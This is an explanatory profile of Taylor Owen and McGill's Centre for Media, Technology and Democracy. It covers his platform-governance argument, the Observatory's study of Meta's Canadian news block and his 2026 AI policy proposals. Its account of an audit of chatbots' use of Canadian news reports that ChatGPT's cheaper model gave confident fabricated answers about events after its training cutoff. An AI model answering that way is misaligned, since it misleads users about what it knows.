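# Taylor Owen and the McGill Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy

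## Owen's career and his argument about digital power

Taylor Owen studies media, technology and public policy at McGill University in Montreal. He holds the Beaverbrook Chair in Media, Ethics and Communications there and is founding director of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, which opened in 2020. His central argument is that governments should set binding rules for large online platforms, meaning services such as Facebook and YouTube that host, rank and set rules for what other people publish. In 2025 the Canadian government appointed him to its AI Strategy Task Force to advise on safe AI systems and public confidence in them, according to McGill University's *Professor Taylor Owen Appointed to Government of Canada AI Strategy Task Force* (2025). His work on AI builds on an older argument about who holds power online, which changed a good deal between 2015 and 2019.

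Owen came to the subject from international relations. Public Policy Forum's biography, *Taylor Owen*, lists a master's degree in geography, a graduate fellowship in genocide studies at Yale, an Oxford doctorate in international relations and geography, and research posts at the London School of Economics and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. He then became research director of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University's journalism school, where he began a long collaboration with the center's director, Emily Bell. By 2015 he had joined the University of British Columbia (UBC) as an assistant professor, covering digital media and global affairs. He moved to McGill in January 2019, as McGill University's *Leading digital media scholar, Taylor Owen, appointed to McGill's Max Bell School* (2018) had announced.

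McGill created Owen's chair in April 2000 with $1.5 million from the Beaverbrook Canadian Foundation, which the newspaper owner and politician Lord Beaverbrook had set up in 1960. McGill Reporter's *Media ethics gets a chair* (2000) quotes Beaverbrook's grandson Timothy Aitken, then the foundation's president, as wanting a holder who was "not frightened of controversy". In McGill University's *New Beaverbrook Chair in Ethics, Media and Communications* (2000), Aitken also described the chair as the cornerstone of a centre that its holder would develop. The communications scholar Marc Raboy, the subject of McGill Reporter's *Marc Raboy*, held the chair before Owen.

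Owen has also been a senior fellow of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, and sat on its board until 2019. CIGI published the fullest statements of his case for regulating platforms.

### *Disruptive Power*

Owen's first argument about digital power centred on the state, with only a small part for companies. He made it in *Disruptive Power: The Crisis of the State in the Digital Age*, which Oxford University Press published in May 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked documents on mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA).

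Owen (2015) starts his argument in *Disruptive Power* by attributing states' power to the tools they held: armed forces, control of the currency, foreign policy and the rule of law. Anyone who wanted to act on the same scale as states had to work through a state or an institution that states had built.

Digital networks weakened that hold by making it easier for people to organise without a hierarchy. The hacker collective Anonymous could attack a government's websites, and Bitcoin's users could move money outside any central bank. Owen covers the domains of state power one at a time, with chapters on dissent, money, the witnessing of distant events, humanitarian aid, diplomacy and the use of algorithms in war. He borrows from the sociologist Manuel Castells the idea that connection has replaced representation as the main seat of power. On this view, power now spreads mainly among connected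 people, who may vote in different countries, rather than passing up to elected representatives and back down.

But states took up the same technology. The book's main example is the NSA's effort to collect as much of the world's online communication as it could. The crisis in Owen's subtitle is the dilemma that disruptive networks create for democratic states. A state that responds with mass surveillance may recover some control, but it damages the open communication and freedom from scrutiny that it is supposed to protect. If it does nothing, it may fail in its duty to keep people safe. Owen accepts that this duty is real and that states need some hierarchy to carry it out. He ends by urging states to tolerate more disruption and transparency, despite the risks.

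In his chapter on diplomacy, Owen discusses Barack Obama's June 2009 speech in Cairo, which shows both the appeal and the weak point of this reasoning. Obama drew on his own experience of Islam and addressed Muslim publics around the world directly, whereas traditional diplomacy would have sent such a message through foreign ministries. His audience could also answer on social media. Owen treats the speech as an example of what a state might achieve if it learned to work as networks do, but he thinks it failed because American policy in the Middle East did not change to match it.

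The political theorist David Runciman (2015), in *Rescuing Democracy in the Age of the Internet*, read the same episode differently. He thought the speech failed because it bypassed governments and asked its audience for approval without giving them a part in any decision. Woodrow Wilson had tried much the same in April 1919, when he lost patience with Italy's representative at the Paris peace talks and published an address to the Italian people in the newspapers. Italian opinion turned out to be very different from what Wilson had imagined. If Runciman is right, better use of the technology would not have helped.

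That reading is part of Runciman's wider objection that Owen has no theory of democracy. Owen treats representation as a form of state control and opposes it to connection, which leaves him no way to join control and connection. Runciman argues that representative institutions join them, because they let many opinions exist alongside a single decision and leave that decision open to revision. Without a theory of democracy, he writes, Owen can only report on disruptions he likes and disruptions he fears. Owen likes live video from war zones because it lets viewers feel the suffering of strangers, but he does not explain how that feeling turns into political action. Runciman is equally unpersuaded by a passage in which Owen credits Twitter with supplying "instantaneity, solidarity and information from trusted elites".

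Runciman's other complaint, which has held up better than any other response to the book, was that Owen's vision was "rather blinkered" about the new hierarchies that digital technology creates. His example was Facebook, which can foster sideways connections among its users while remaining closed and tightly controlled itself.

Other readers were kinder or less thorough. Library Journal's short notice, *Disruptive Power*, recommended the book without objection, though the reviewer noted its darker side, a possible future of states without geographic, economic or political boundaries. A reader's post on BookWyrm, *Review of 'Disruptive power' on 'Goodreads'*, makes a fair point about the book's construction. The reader had been questioning Owen's account for most of the book, but Owen waits until page 184 of 210 to concede that "there is reason to question the narrative of empowerment" he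 has followed up to then.

### From the state to the companies

Owen changed his main subject within about three years of the book, and his work with Bell shows the change fairly clearly. In 2016 they published *Journalism After Snowden*, a collection of essays on what state surveillance does to a free press. Their 2017 Tow Center report, *The Platform Press*, instead treated a handful of companies as the threat. Bell and Owen argued that Facebook, Google, Twitter and Snapchat had gone beyond distributing journalism and now controlled what audiences saw, who earned money from their attention, and even which formats of journalism could do well. A newspaper that relied on Facebook for readers had to adapt to a ranking system that it could not inspect and that Facebook could change overnight.

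This claim about dependence is stronger than the popular claim that platforms killed the newspapers. Newspaper circulation in the United States, Canada and Australia peaked in the 1980s. Advertising revenue started to fall after 2000 and collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis. By then, the industry had also taken on heavy debt. Platforms worsened the industry's position and then gained power over the remaining publishers.

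The election of Donald Trump in 2016, with Russian operatives active on American social media, made the subject urgent. Owen treats the election as a catalyst and two decades of light regulation as the root cause. In April 2018 UBC and the Public Policy Forum, an Ottawa think tank, held a two-day workshop on the problem. It led to *Democracy Divided* (Greenspon and Owen, 2018), a set of policy options for governments that Owen wrote with Edward Greenspon, the forum's president. *Democracy Divided* calls the internet the greatest advance in communications since the printing press, then discusses its consolidation by a few global companies. A month after the workshop Owen wrote in the Financial Post that giving citizens a right to the data collected about them "radically changes the power dynamic of the platform economy", a line quoted in UBC News' *Data governance in the digital age* (2018).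 His focus had shifted since 2015 from what networks do to states to how states could give citizens some leverage over companies.

### The case for platform governance

In 2019, Owen set out the new position before legislators in Ottawa, in the introduction to a CIGI essay series, and in a longer CIGI paper that November. He settled on the term platform governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company rules that decide how platforms operate and to whom they answer. Scholars were using the term in a similar way. Gorwa (2019), in *What is platform governance?*, studied both how platforms govern their users and how outside political forces try to shape what the companies do.

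Owen's account of the problem is largely economic. In his introduction to CIGI's *Models for Platform Governance* (2019), he compares platforms to shopping malls, which are open to the public but managed for private ends. Platforms earn money from users' attention and data. If a design that holds attention also spreads falsehoods or hurts someone's mental health, the company keeps the revenue while the public bears the harm. Economists call such harm an externality, and the usual remedy is regulation, since the company has no financial reason to reduce it.

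Owen divides the harms into three groups. The social harms include a more toxic public conversation, misinformation, polarisation and worse mental health. The economic harms are monopoly and a few firms' control over data and advertising. The democratic harms are a shortage of reliable information for voters and threats to elections.

He told the legislators that these were symptoms of a problem that was "not one of bad actors but one of structure", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He traced each symptom to a design choice. Ranking for engagement rewards whatever spreads fastest. Private group messaging lets people spread incitement without scrutiny. A service built for the whole world needs automated moderation, which makes mistakes on a global scale. He expected self-regulation to fail because shareholders want growth, and growth comes from the revenue model that causes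 these problems.

This emphasis on design sets Owen apart from much of the Canadian debate, which has focused on online harms, the policy term for serious injuries linked to online services, such as child sexual exploitation, incitement to violence and inducement to self-harm. Owen does not dispute that these harms are serious, but he objects to policy that addresses only them. He considered the Christchurch Call, a voluntary pledge by governments and technology companies after a gunman livestreamed his attack on New Zealand mosques in March 2019, a missed opportunity. In a column excerpted in McGill University's *Taylor Owen in The Globe and Mail* (2019), he wrote that it had no enforceable mandates and that it treated the symptom rather than the disease by concentrating on terrorism and hate speech.

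Since no single law could reach all of this, Owen divided policy into three areas. Content policy deals with what circulates on platforms, how far it spreads and whether it is legal. Data policy concerns people's rights over information about them, including the right to take it elsewhere. Competition policy covers mergers, monopoly and the separation of a platform from the other products its owner sells on it. He wanted governments to pursue all three together, because departments that work alone tend to solve one part of the problem and ignore the rest. The CIGI introduction also sorts fourteen policies by the level at which governments should act and by what Owen calls regulatory risk, roughly how complex and contested a measure is. Rearranged as a grid, his scheme looks like this:

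| Level of action | Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | Civic journalism; digital literacy | Limits on mergers and acquisitions | Content moderation |
| International coordination | Advertising transparency; research | Identification of bots; modernised antitrust | Liability; data rights |
| International collaboration | Fair taxation | Cyber security against misinformation; data portability and interoperability | Algorithmic accountability |

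The scheme is a useful overview, though Owen says it is not definitive. It is hard to reconcile with his claim that the delay is mostly due to a lack of political will. In his text, he lists stronger privacy rights and limits on acquisitions among the measures with wide consensus and little risk, but his classification rates data rights as high risk and acquisition limits as moderate risk. Governments that hesitated over these measures may have had better reasons than he allowed.

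The case for acting internationally is partly about bargaining power. A global company can absorb or resist one country's rules, particularly a country of Canada's size, but it would find it much harder to ignore the same demand from several large markets. Owen does not want a single world regulator. He would leave speech to national law, because countries set different limits on it, and have them learn from one another's attempts. He wants governments to align their demands on advertising rules, and to go further on AI standards by working jointly so that the same rules apply everywhere. In *The Case for Platform Governance*, Owen (2019) describes the aim as a system that can limit social costs and hold "these new institutions of power democratically accountable".

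It is doubtful that all of that can be achieved at once. In *Global platform governance*, Blayne Haggart describes a trilemma in which democracy, national sovereignty and global platform governance cannot all coexist. A global rule binds a country whose voters may reject it, but if every country can opt out, the rule is not global. Haggart would ask who sets and interprets the rules under any plan. Owen's division of labour eases the problem for speech, where each parliament keeps control, but helps much less with AI standards. The International Grand Committee on Big Data, Privacy and Democracy, which Owen hoped would coordinate the work, was a self-selected group of parliamentarians with no power to bind anyone.

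Owen has since extended the scheme without changing its logic. In 2021-22, he, Nanjala Nyabola and Heidi Tworek added a fourth area, infrastructure. In *About the Series*, Tworek and Owen use it for generative AI, labour rights, geopolitics and the environment, in a set of 16 short pieces that apply the framework to Canada.

### What he kept and what he dropped

Owen kept asking the same basic question after his subject changed. In 2015, as Utah Public Radio's *Disruptive Power in the Digital Age on Tuesday's Access Utah* (2015) worded it, he was asking what new institutions could moderate emerging power structures and preserve accountability and the rule of law. He was asking almost the same thing in 2019. He also kept the view that governments have been trying to manage a networked world with institutions designed for an earlier one.

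Owen dropped most of his optimism about connection. The book had presented Twitter as a possible source of solidarity, but four years later he counted it among the firms that had privatised the public sphere. The state, which the book described as a declining power that was most dangerous when it tried to recover, became in his work on platforms the only actor strong enough to hold the companies accountable. This partly answers Runciman's objections, since the later work focuses on Facebook and gives elected governments a definite job. But the book's warning about surveillance has nearly disappeared. A regulator with power over data and content could misuse it, and *Disruptive Power* would probably have included a chapter on how. In the 2019 texts, Owen worries mainly that governments will do too little.

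### How much do platforms change what people believe?

Owen lists polarisation and misinformation among the harms of platforms, and in the CIGI introduction he cites no evidence for this. The most serious objection to his platform argument is that researchers have since run large experiments, and many of the effects they measured were small or absent.

The best-known experiments took place around the 2020 US election, when Meta let academics alter the feeds of users who had consented. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not measurably change. In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent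 but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some 23,000 users. They found no measurable effect on how people felt about the other party or whether they believed false claims.

Newer studies qualify these findings without overturning them. Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter. Over ten days, this shifted feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, a modest effect. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that switching the ranking algorithm on moved users' views on several political questions in a conservative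 direction over seven weeks, while switching it off did not move them back. They found no significant effect on hostility between the parties. Their results suggest that the Meta experiments found no effect partly because users had already chosen whom to follow under the algorithm's influence, and a chronological feed did not undo those choices.

Experiments of this kind also compare people who all live in a society with platforms, and they last only weeks or months, so they cannot show what a decade of ranking for engagement did to newspapers or to the way politicians talk. Platforms still decide what data outsiders can see, which leaves researchers with little insight into systemic harms, according to Columbia World Projects' *Digital Platform Governance at a Crossroads* (2026). This poor access is a reason to be unsure about the size of an effect, but it does not justify assuming a large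 one, so it does not support the strong claim.

Owen's closest thing to a reply predates these experiments. He told the legislators that disinformation and similar problems are symptoms of a structure. If so, a weak result for one symptom does not disprove the diagnosis. That defence works well for monopoly, opaque advertising and the harvesting of personal data, which are problems whether or not anyone's vote changes. It works badly for the claim that platforms polarise the public, a causal claim that has to hold up when measured. The competition and data parts of his case therefore look stronger than the part about belief, although the part about belief has probably done more to attract an audience.

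Owen and Bell might have dealt with this in a book they planned to write together. McGill University's *Taylor Owen* and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Taylor Owen* list it as forthcoming from Yale University Press in 2021, while the Trudeau Foundation's *Taylor Owen* gives the date as 2022. It does not seem to have appeared. In July 2026 the Centre's page still described it as forthcoming, and the Public Policy Forum does not include it among Owen's books.

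## How the Centre is organised and what it produces

The Centre is part of McGill's Max Bell School of Public Policy. In the McGill Reporter's launch announcement, Owen said the Centre's research would help the public and policymakers reduce "the harms embedded in the design and use of emerging technologies". This repeats his earlier argument that much of the harm starts with design. Chris Ragan, the school's director, justified the Centre on more practical grounds. He said other groups tended to study either technology or media, while this one would examine how both affect policy.

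The Centre began with three research streams and now has six themes, which its *About the Centre* lists as election monitoring and information integrity, AI and democracy, online harms, youth, journalism, and climate. Much of its work concerns Canada's information ecosystem, meaning the people, media outlets, platforms and AI systems through which the public gets information.

### The Observatory and the merger

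Most of the Centre's data come from the Media Ecosystem Observatory, which is a year older than the Centre. Owen and the political scientist Peter Loewen, then at the University of Toronto, started it with colleagues before the 2019 federal election. In 2024 they explained their reasons to the Foreign Interference Commission, a federal inquiry into foreign meddling in Canadian elections. According to its *Interview Summary*, they thought nobody in Canada could properly track what was circulating online, and they doubted that findings from other countries would apply. They also wanted to combine data on how information spreads with surveys of how people respond to it.

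In April 2026 the Media Ecosystem Observatory reported on twenty YouTube channels, with nearly forty million views between them, whose AI-generated videos presented Alberta's secession and annexation by the United States as normal. Its researchers analysed 4,474 videos, documented coordination among the channels and asked YouTube to disclose what it knew about who ran them. The channels came down after news organisations covered the story.

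The Observatory and the Centre merged under the Centre's name in October 2025. Anna Jahn, the executive director, runs the merged organisation and develops its research, policy and public engagement programmes. She came from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, where she was senior director of public policy and inclusion (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Welcoming Anna Jahn as Executive Director*, 2025). Aengus Bridgman directs the Observatory and is the Centre's associate director for research. The Centre lists Helen Hayes as associate director of policy, and she is lead author of the recommendations from its youth forums.

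Owen remains founding director and the Observatory's principal investigator. His 2026 publications for the Centre are mostly policy advice, including a memo for the AI Strategy Task Force and a paper on chatbots with Hayes. He did not co-write the Centre's main study of Meta's news block, but he is thanked in it for his help.

### Funding and independence

The Centre names its funders but does not say how much each gives. Its *Funders* list includes two federal departments, Canadian Heritage and Global Affairs Canada, and the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), a federal agency that funds academic research. Private funders include the Beaverbrook, Max Bell and Rossy foundations.

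Other sources give amounts for some grants. The largest is $5.5 million over three years for the Canadian Digital Media Research Network, a group of research organisations that the Observatory coordinates. Hemmadi (2023) reported in *New media research network at McGill, U of T launches with $5.5M* that this money pays for student research teams and data collection at McGill, Toronto and partner institutes, so Owen's group keeps only part of it. Canadian Heritage's *The Digital Ecosystem Research Challenge* records a federal contribution of $1,196,205 to the Max Bell School in 2019-20. The project it funded supplied data on the 2019 election to 17 other research projects. Max Bell Foundation's *Information ecosystem integrity and citizen resilience* lists $312,570 for 2023-24 to engage the public in a discussion of online harms. The Centre does not appear to publish a total budget, so it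 is hard to say what share comes from government.

Owen and Loewen expected from the start to need government money because collecting data on this scale is expensive. But they told the inquiry that they wanted police, intelligence agencies and other officials kept out of the monitoring, and that the Observatory takes no direction from government. The Observatory does meet every month with the Protecting Democracy Unit in the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. The researchers say officials receive the same information as the public.

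The network's reliance on having its grant renewed is probably a greater danger than direct orders. Owen Ripley, a senior Canadian Heritage official, told the Foreign Interference Commission that the programme behind the network had no permanent funding and that its money was due to run out in March 2025. The network was then preparing to monitor the next federal election, and its leaders said they could do so only if the funding continued. A group in that position has some reason to avoid embarrassing the department that funds it, even if nobody there asks for anything. The Observatory did monitor the 2025 election, and its website still names Canadian Heritage as the network's funder.

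Owen is also a member of the governing council of SSHRC, another of the Centre's funders, according to a Media Ecosystem Observatory staff page. This is relevant to assessing the Centre's independence, though it does not show that he influenced any grant to the Centre.

Some critics reject the claim of independence outright. On the partisan website The Canada Files, *Canada's government funds 'independent' network whose report smeared Russia supporting Conservatives* attacks what is apparently the same network for wanting to silence "Russian narratives" so that only approved truth can circulate. Owen had come close to answering this criticism in 2023, when he told Hemmadi that the network was "not a fact-checking exercise" and that partner governments should not decide which information is true or false. But his description does not fit every member. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Canadian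 Digital Media Research Network* includes DisinfoWatch, which debunks foreign disinformation.

The network has also played down a threat in its published findings. In August 2024 more than 100 suspicious accounts on X praised a rally in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, by the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre. The researchers concluded that a single amateur, rather than an organised political operation, was probably responsible. Cases like this are better evidence of independence than the Centre's many calls for stronger regulation, since a government that already wants to regulate platforms loses little when an adviser tells it to go further. Publishing a finding that one of the government's laws had done harm would be a harder test of independence, and the Observatory's work on Meta came close to such a finding.

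### What happened when Meta removed news

Parliament passed the Online News Act in June 2023. It required large digital companies to negotiate payments to Canadian news organisations, and in practice it applied only to Google and Meta. Google negotiated an exemption, while Meta blocked news for Canadian users of Facebook and Instagram. The block was fully in place by 9 August 2023.

Parker, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Old News, New Reality*, measured what followed. They identified Canadian news outlets and their social media accounts by hand, then compared activity on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X between 26 May and 19 June 2023 with the same weeks of 2024. They also surveyed 1,463 adults in July 2024.

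Outlets lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Meta's two platforms. Engagement rose by 24% on TikTok but fell by 22% on YouTube, and it fell by about 43% across the five platforms overall. Of 770 outlets that had been active on social media, 215 had stopped posting anywhere, and all but three of those were local. Many local outlets had relied on Facebook and never built an audience on another platform.

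The survey suggests that most Canadians did not notice the block. Only 22% knew about it, and 70% of Facebook users said they still used Facebook for news. Some of them were probably seeing screenshots of news articles. In the Facebook political groups the researchers followed, the number of these screenshots tripled in the four months after the block, and they drew as much engagement as news links had before. Nieman Lab's *Screenshots are one big winner of Meta's news ban in Canada* concluded from the preliminary results that publishers had suffered while users seemed to be getting on fine.

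The Centre's most prominently repeated figure, a loss of 11 million views of journalism a day, is less reliable than the engagement figures. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* explains that the researchers could not see views, so they multiplied lost engagements by American ratios of 18 views per engagement on Facebook and 57 on Instagram. The ratios came from the Meta experiments around the 2020 US election. Canadians reading news in 2023 may have behaved differently, and a modest difference in either ratio would change the total by millions.

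The study also has no comparison group. Given the state of local news, some small outlets would have become inactive that year anyway, so it is uncertain whether Meta's decision caused all 212 local cases. The drop in engagement on Facebook and Instagram is much easier to attribute to that decision, because Meta removed the content.

The researchers also did not measure whether people turned to news websites or apps, although they found no sign of a move to news on other social platforms. Pixel Envy's *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago* fairly criticised this omission soon after the study was published. The study also states that Canadians now learn about politics on Meta's platforms through a "more biased and less factual lens", but it did not measure bias or accuracy across those platforms. In the political groups, it found less news rather than a surge of misinformation.

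Canadian Heritage, whose minister had introduced the Act, partly funded this research. The study puts most of the blame on Meta and says the circulating screenshots should arguably bring Meta back under the law. It says little about whether the government should have foreseen the block, which Meta had threatened. The Observatory's leaders were more open about the law's possible drawbacks when they spoke to the inquiry. Loewen questioned whether the Act would leave news organisations better or worse off financially, and Owen thought the answer would vary by publication.

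Under the Act, Google agreed to pay $100 million a year, indexed to inflation, in return for a five-year exemption, The Tyee (2025) reported. Sophia Crabbe-Field, lead author of the Centre's history of the Act, called this funding reliable and greatly needed. But journalism's visibility has not recovered in the same way. *Canada's online information ecosystem has fundamentally changed* (Media Ecosystem Observatory, June 2026), which drew on nearly nine million posts and a survey of 1,518 people, found that political influencers and other non-journalists were filling more of the space that journalism had lost.

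This kind of research has become harder. The 2024 study relied on CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for tracking public posts, which the company was about to close. The Observatory now does much of its work by collecting publicly visible data without asking platforms for permission. It publishes its methods and limits the personal data it keeps.

### How AI models use Canadian journalism

The Online News Act dealt with companies that link to news. AI models can answer a question about the news directly, which may leave the reader with no reason to follow a link. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) tested how OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok answer such questions. No Canadian publisher had a licensing deal with an AI company comparable to those in the United States and Britain, and several of the largest were suing OpenAI in Ontario.

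In one part of the audit, Bridgman and Owen looked for signs that the models had learned from Canadian journalism during training. With web search turned off, they asked a cheaper model and a flagship model from each company about each of 2,267 prominent stories in English and French from January 2024 to February 2026. Stories published after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends, served as a control.

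The models showed at least partial knowledge in 74% of responses about earlier stories, and 92% of those responses gave no source. Accuracy fell at the cutoff from 37% to 11% for the cheaper models and from 48% to 7% for the flagships. This drop is good evidence that the models' knowledge of the events came from training, but it does not show which texts supplied it. Bridgman and Owen acknowledge that some of the same facts could have come from wire services or Wikipedia.

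The 74% figure is weaker evidence because the measure of knowledge also counted confident fabrications. ChatGPT's cheaper model seemed to have at least partial knowledge in 72% of its responses about events too recent to be in its training data, but most of those answers were wrong. Claude's cheaper model usually declined to answer, so it scored lower on knowledge even though its responses were more honest about the limits of its knowledge.

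The audit's other part, which is closer to what a reader experiences, tested the cheaper models with web search on. Bridgman and Owen asked them about 140 articles that seven Canadian outlets published in February 2026, varying how directly each question referred to the article and whether it asked for citations. This produced 3,360 responses. The first two columns below come from general questions that didn't ask for sources, and the last comes from questions that named the outlet and asked for citations.

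| Model | Covered some of the article's distinctive reporting | Linked to a Canadian news site | Named the outlet when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54% | 29% | 86% |
| Claude | 72% | 66% | 97% |
| Gemini | 81% | 69% | 95% |
| Grok | 59% | 45% | 74% |

Without a prompt, the models named the original outlet in 1% to 16% of responses. The gap supports the claim that companies could credit newsrooms more often if they chose to, at least when a model has just searched the web. It is weaker evidence for answers drawn from training, where a model may have no reliable record of which outlet reported a fact. Paywalls made little difference. The models covered distinctive reporting from 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones, usually because another site carried the same news.

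Bridgman and Owen argue that these answers can substitute for the articles, but their threshold for substitution is low. Only 1.6% of responses to general questions reproduced passages word for word and 7.9% paraphrased closely, while 56.8% covered part of the reporting. The audit did not observe readers, so it does not show how many would otherwise have visited the news site. It also did not cover Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, which may be where most people see AI-written news.

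The audit's method was experimental. Claude helped at every stage, from study design to drafting, although it was also one of the products being tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged whether responses covered the reporting. Qwen, a Chinese model, repeated the coding, with substantial agreement on that question and much weaker agreement on accuracy. Bridgman and Owen say one or both of them checked all the content, but they reviewed only 100 coded responses by hand. The audit cost about US$252 in model fees, so it would be cheap to repeat. Repeating it would be useful because the results describe the models as they were on two days in February 2026.

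One check is reported inconsistently and needs correcting. According to a footnote, a small test of flagship models with web search found no significant differences from the cheaper ones. According to the methodology section, one of four comparisons was significant. That section also calls the result for Canadian links non-significant but gives a p-value below 0.001. The main figures do not depend on this test, but it is the basis for the claim that they also hold for flagship models.

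*Our Work*, part of the Centre's publicity, states that AI companies built their products with Canadian journalism "without permission and without compensation". This goes beyond what the audit can show, because an audit of model answers cannot establish where the training data came from or on what terms a company obtained it. The claim may well be true, and the Ontario lawsuit may settle part of it.

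### Public consultation

The Centre also uses commissions and forums to develop policy. The Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression, which Owen co-chaired, began by asking what Canada should do about online hate speech. Its 2021 report, *Harms Reduction*, proposed a legal duty to act responsibly, which would require online services to assess and reduce the risks their own design creates. A new regulator would enforce the duty. The commission also wanted a social media council, stronger transparency rules and an online tribunal for disputes over content.

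The sixth proposal was a fast way to remove content that poses an imminent threat to a person. Although Owen emphasises design, the commission allowed these orders against single posts in emergencies and left the rest to the general duty. Its final report in 2022 focused on making platforms more transparent and accountable to Canadian users.

Gen(Z)AI applies a similar approach to young people and AI. Its forums covered chatbots, information integrity, data privacy and age assurance (any method of establishing a user's age). The Centre's *Press Releases & Statements* dates the resulting recommendations on AI and online harms to 30 April 2026, six weeks before the government tabled its online safety bill. Forums can show what young people conclude after discussing a subject at length, but the Centre would need a representative survey to measure how common a view is among young Canadians.

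For an older project on public use of facial recognition, Owen, the computer scientist Derek Ruths, Stephanie Cairns and colleagues wrote two briefings in 2020. One examined the implications of a moratorium in Canada and the other the conditions for lifting it. The Centre still lists both among its publications. Owen later took the same approach when he proposed a conditional pause on social media for under-16s. A moratorium with exit conditions is easier to defend than a permanent ban, but its effect depends heavily on who decides whether the conditions have been met.

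### Podcasts

Owen reaches a wider audience through podcasts. He hosted *Big Tech*, which he made with CIGI, and now hosts *Machines Like Us*, an interview programme on AI and other new technologies. He sometimes uses it to present the Centre's work. Metacast's *The Changing Face of Election Interference* describes an episode from the 2025 election campaign in which he interviewed Bridgman about threats to the vote and identified the Observatory as a project they run together.

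He also records episodes with people whose remedies differ from his. On 23 October 2026 he recorded one at McGill with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who will join the Max Bell School in June 2027. DeWolf (2026) reported in *The social media landscape looks grim* that Zuckerman traced the internet's problems to its reliance on advertising and argued for publicly supported digital services. Owen's work on platforms has mostly focused on how governments should regulate the existing companies, whereas Zuckerman wants governments to help pay for alternatives.

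## Owen's 2026 proposals for governing AI

In September 2025 the federal government began a 30-day "national sprint" of consultation to renew its AI strategy and named a task force whose members would consult their own networks and send in recommendations. The federal innovation ministry (ISED) lists eight themes on its *AI Strategy Task Force* page, and Owen worked on safe AI systems and public trust with Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo; Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the Canadian company Cohere; and Doyin Adeyemi, a law and business student at the University of Toronto.

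Most of the other themes concerned adoption, investment, skills and infrastructure. Scassa criticised the short deadlines and the task force's limited expertise in regulation in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*. Some civil society groups boycotted the process and set up their own. Owen shared part of this criticism, telling the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research in February 2026 that the panel had few governance or privacy experts and that he would probably have designed it differently (*Evidence*, 2026).

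The AI task force's 28 members produced 32 reports, and the public sent in more than 11,000 submissions, as BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* reported. Owen wrote his final report with Helen Hayes and dated it 22 January 2026.

### The argument about trust

In *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, Owen (2026) makes much the same diagnosis of AI as he did of platforms in 2019. He argues that companies design and release AI systems in response to commercial incentives and bear little legal responsibility for the risks. Voluntary ethics frameworks leave those incentives in place, so he wants binding duties and a regulator that can enforce them.

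He then connects safety to the government's goal of getting more Canadians to use AI, since people will hesitate to adopt systems they distrust. Engineers may fail to make the systems trustworthy, or may succeed without convincing the public, so Owen argues that trust has to come from the democratic institutions that govern AI. Similarly, few patients can evaluate a drug themselves, and most rely on the regulator that approved it.

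Owen supports this argument with polls, most of them by other organisations. The consulting firm KPMG found that 46% of Canadians see AI systems as trustworthy and 32% think the benefits outweigh the risks. The telecommunications company Telus found 88% support for stronger governance. Leger, a polling firm, found that 78% feared AI would spread false information during elections, 70% were concerned about their children using chatbots and 85% wanted government oversight. In its work on the 2025 election, the Centre's own network found that 80% were concerned about misleading AI-generated content and 80% wanted penalties for AI-generated disinformation.

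These polls are good evidence that concern is widespread and that Canadians like the idea of rules, but they show little about which rules people want or what they would give up to have them. None of them tests whether a new regulator would make people trust AI more, and Owen's argument depends on this. In an Abacus Data poll cited by BetaKit, 52% of respondents did not trust Ottawa to supervise AI in the public interest. That is a problem for Owen, because a regulator would have to earn the public's trust before it could increase trust in AI companies.

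KPMG's study, which ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI and 44th on AI training and literacy, also fits more than one explanation. The government later cited both rankings in its strategy and concluded that low literacy and low trust were holding back adoption. Owen told the committee that Canadians had a governance gap rather than a literacy gap, because they were making reasonable judgments about products that companies had released without meaningful oversight.

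### Three priorities and two failed bills

Owen groups his measures under three priorities and assigns most of them to one of two bills that Parliament had already considered.

| Priority | Amended Online Harms Act | Amended Consumer Privacy Protection Act | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen safety | A Digital Safety Commission that can demand data, audit algorithms and impose penalties; duties to assess and reduce risks; age-appropriate design | None | None |
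| Information ecosystem integrity | Access to company data for outside researchers | Labels and watermarks for AI content; disclosure of sources, including training data | Support for journalism and other reliable information |
| Democratic legitimacy | An ombudsperson to receive complaints and investigate harms | Rights to move and delete personal data; human review of consequential automated decisions | Citizens' assemblies and advisory councils |

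The safety measures are the most detailed. Companies would have to remove child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, and reduce users' exposure to fraud. For children, Owen wants impact assessments, high privacy by default and protocols for chatbots to follow when a user is in crisis.

On information, Owen suggests that "an independent monitoring or observatory body" help researchers get company data. Researchers need better access, but Owen's own Media Ecosystem Observatory would be an obvious candidate for the role. The democratic measures are the vaguest. He proposes standing assemblies of representative citizens but doesn't say what a government would have to do with their conclusions.

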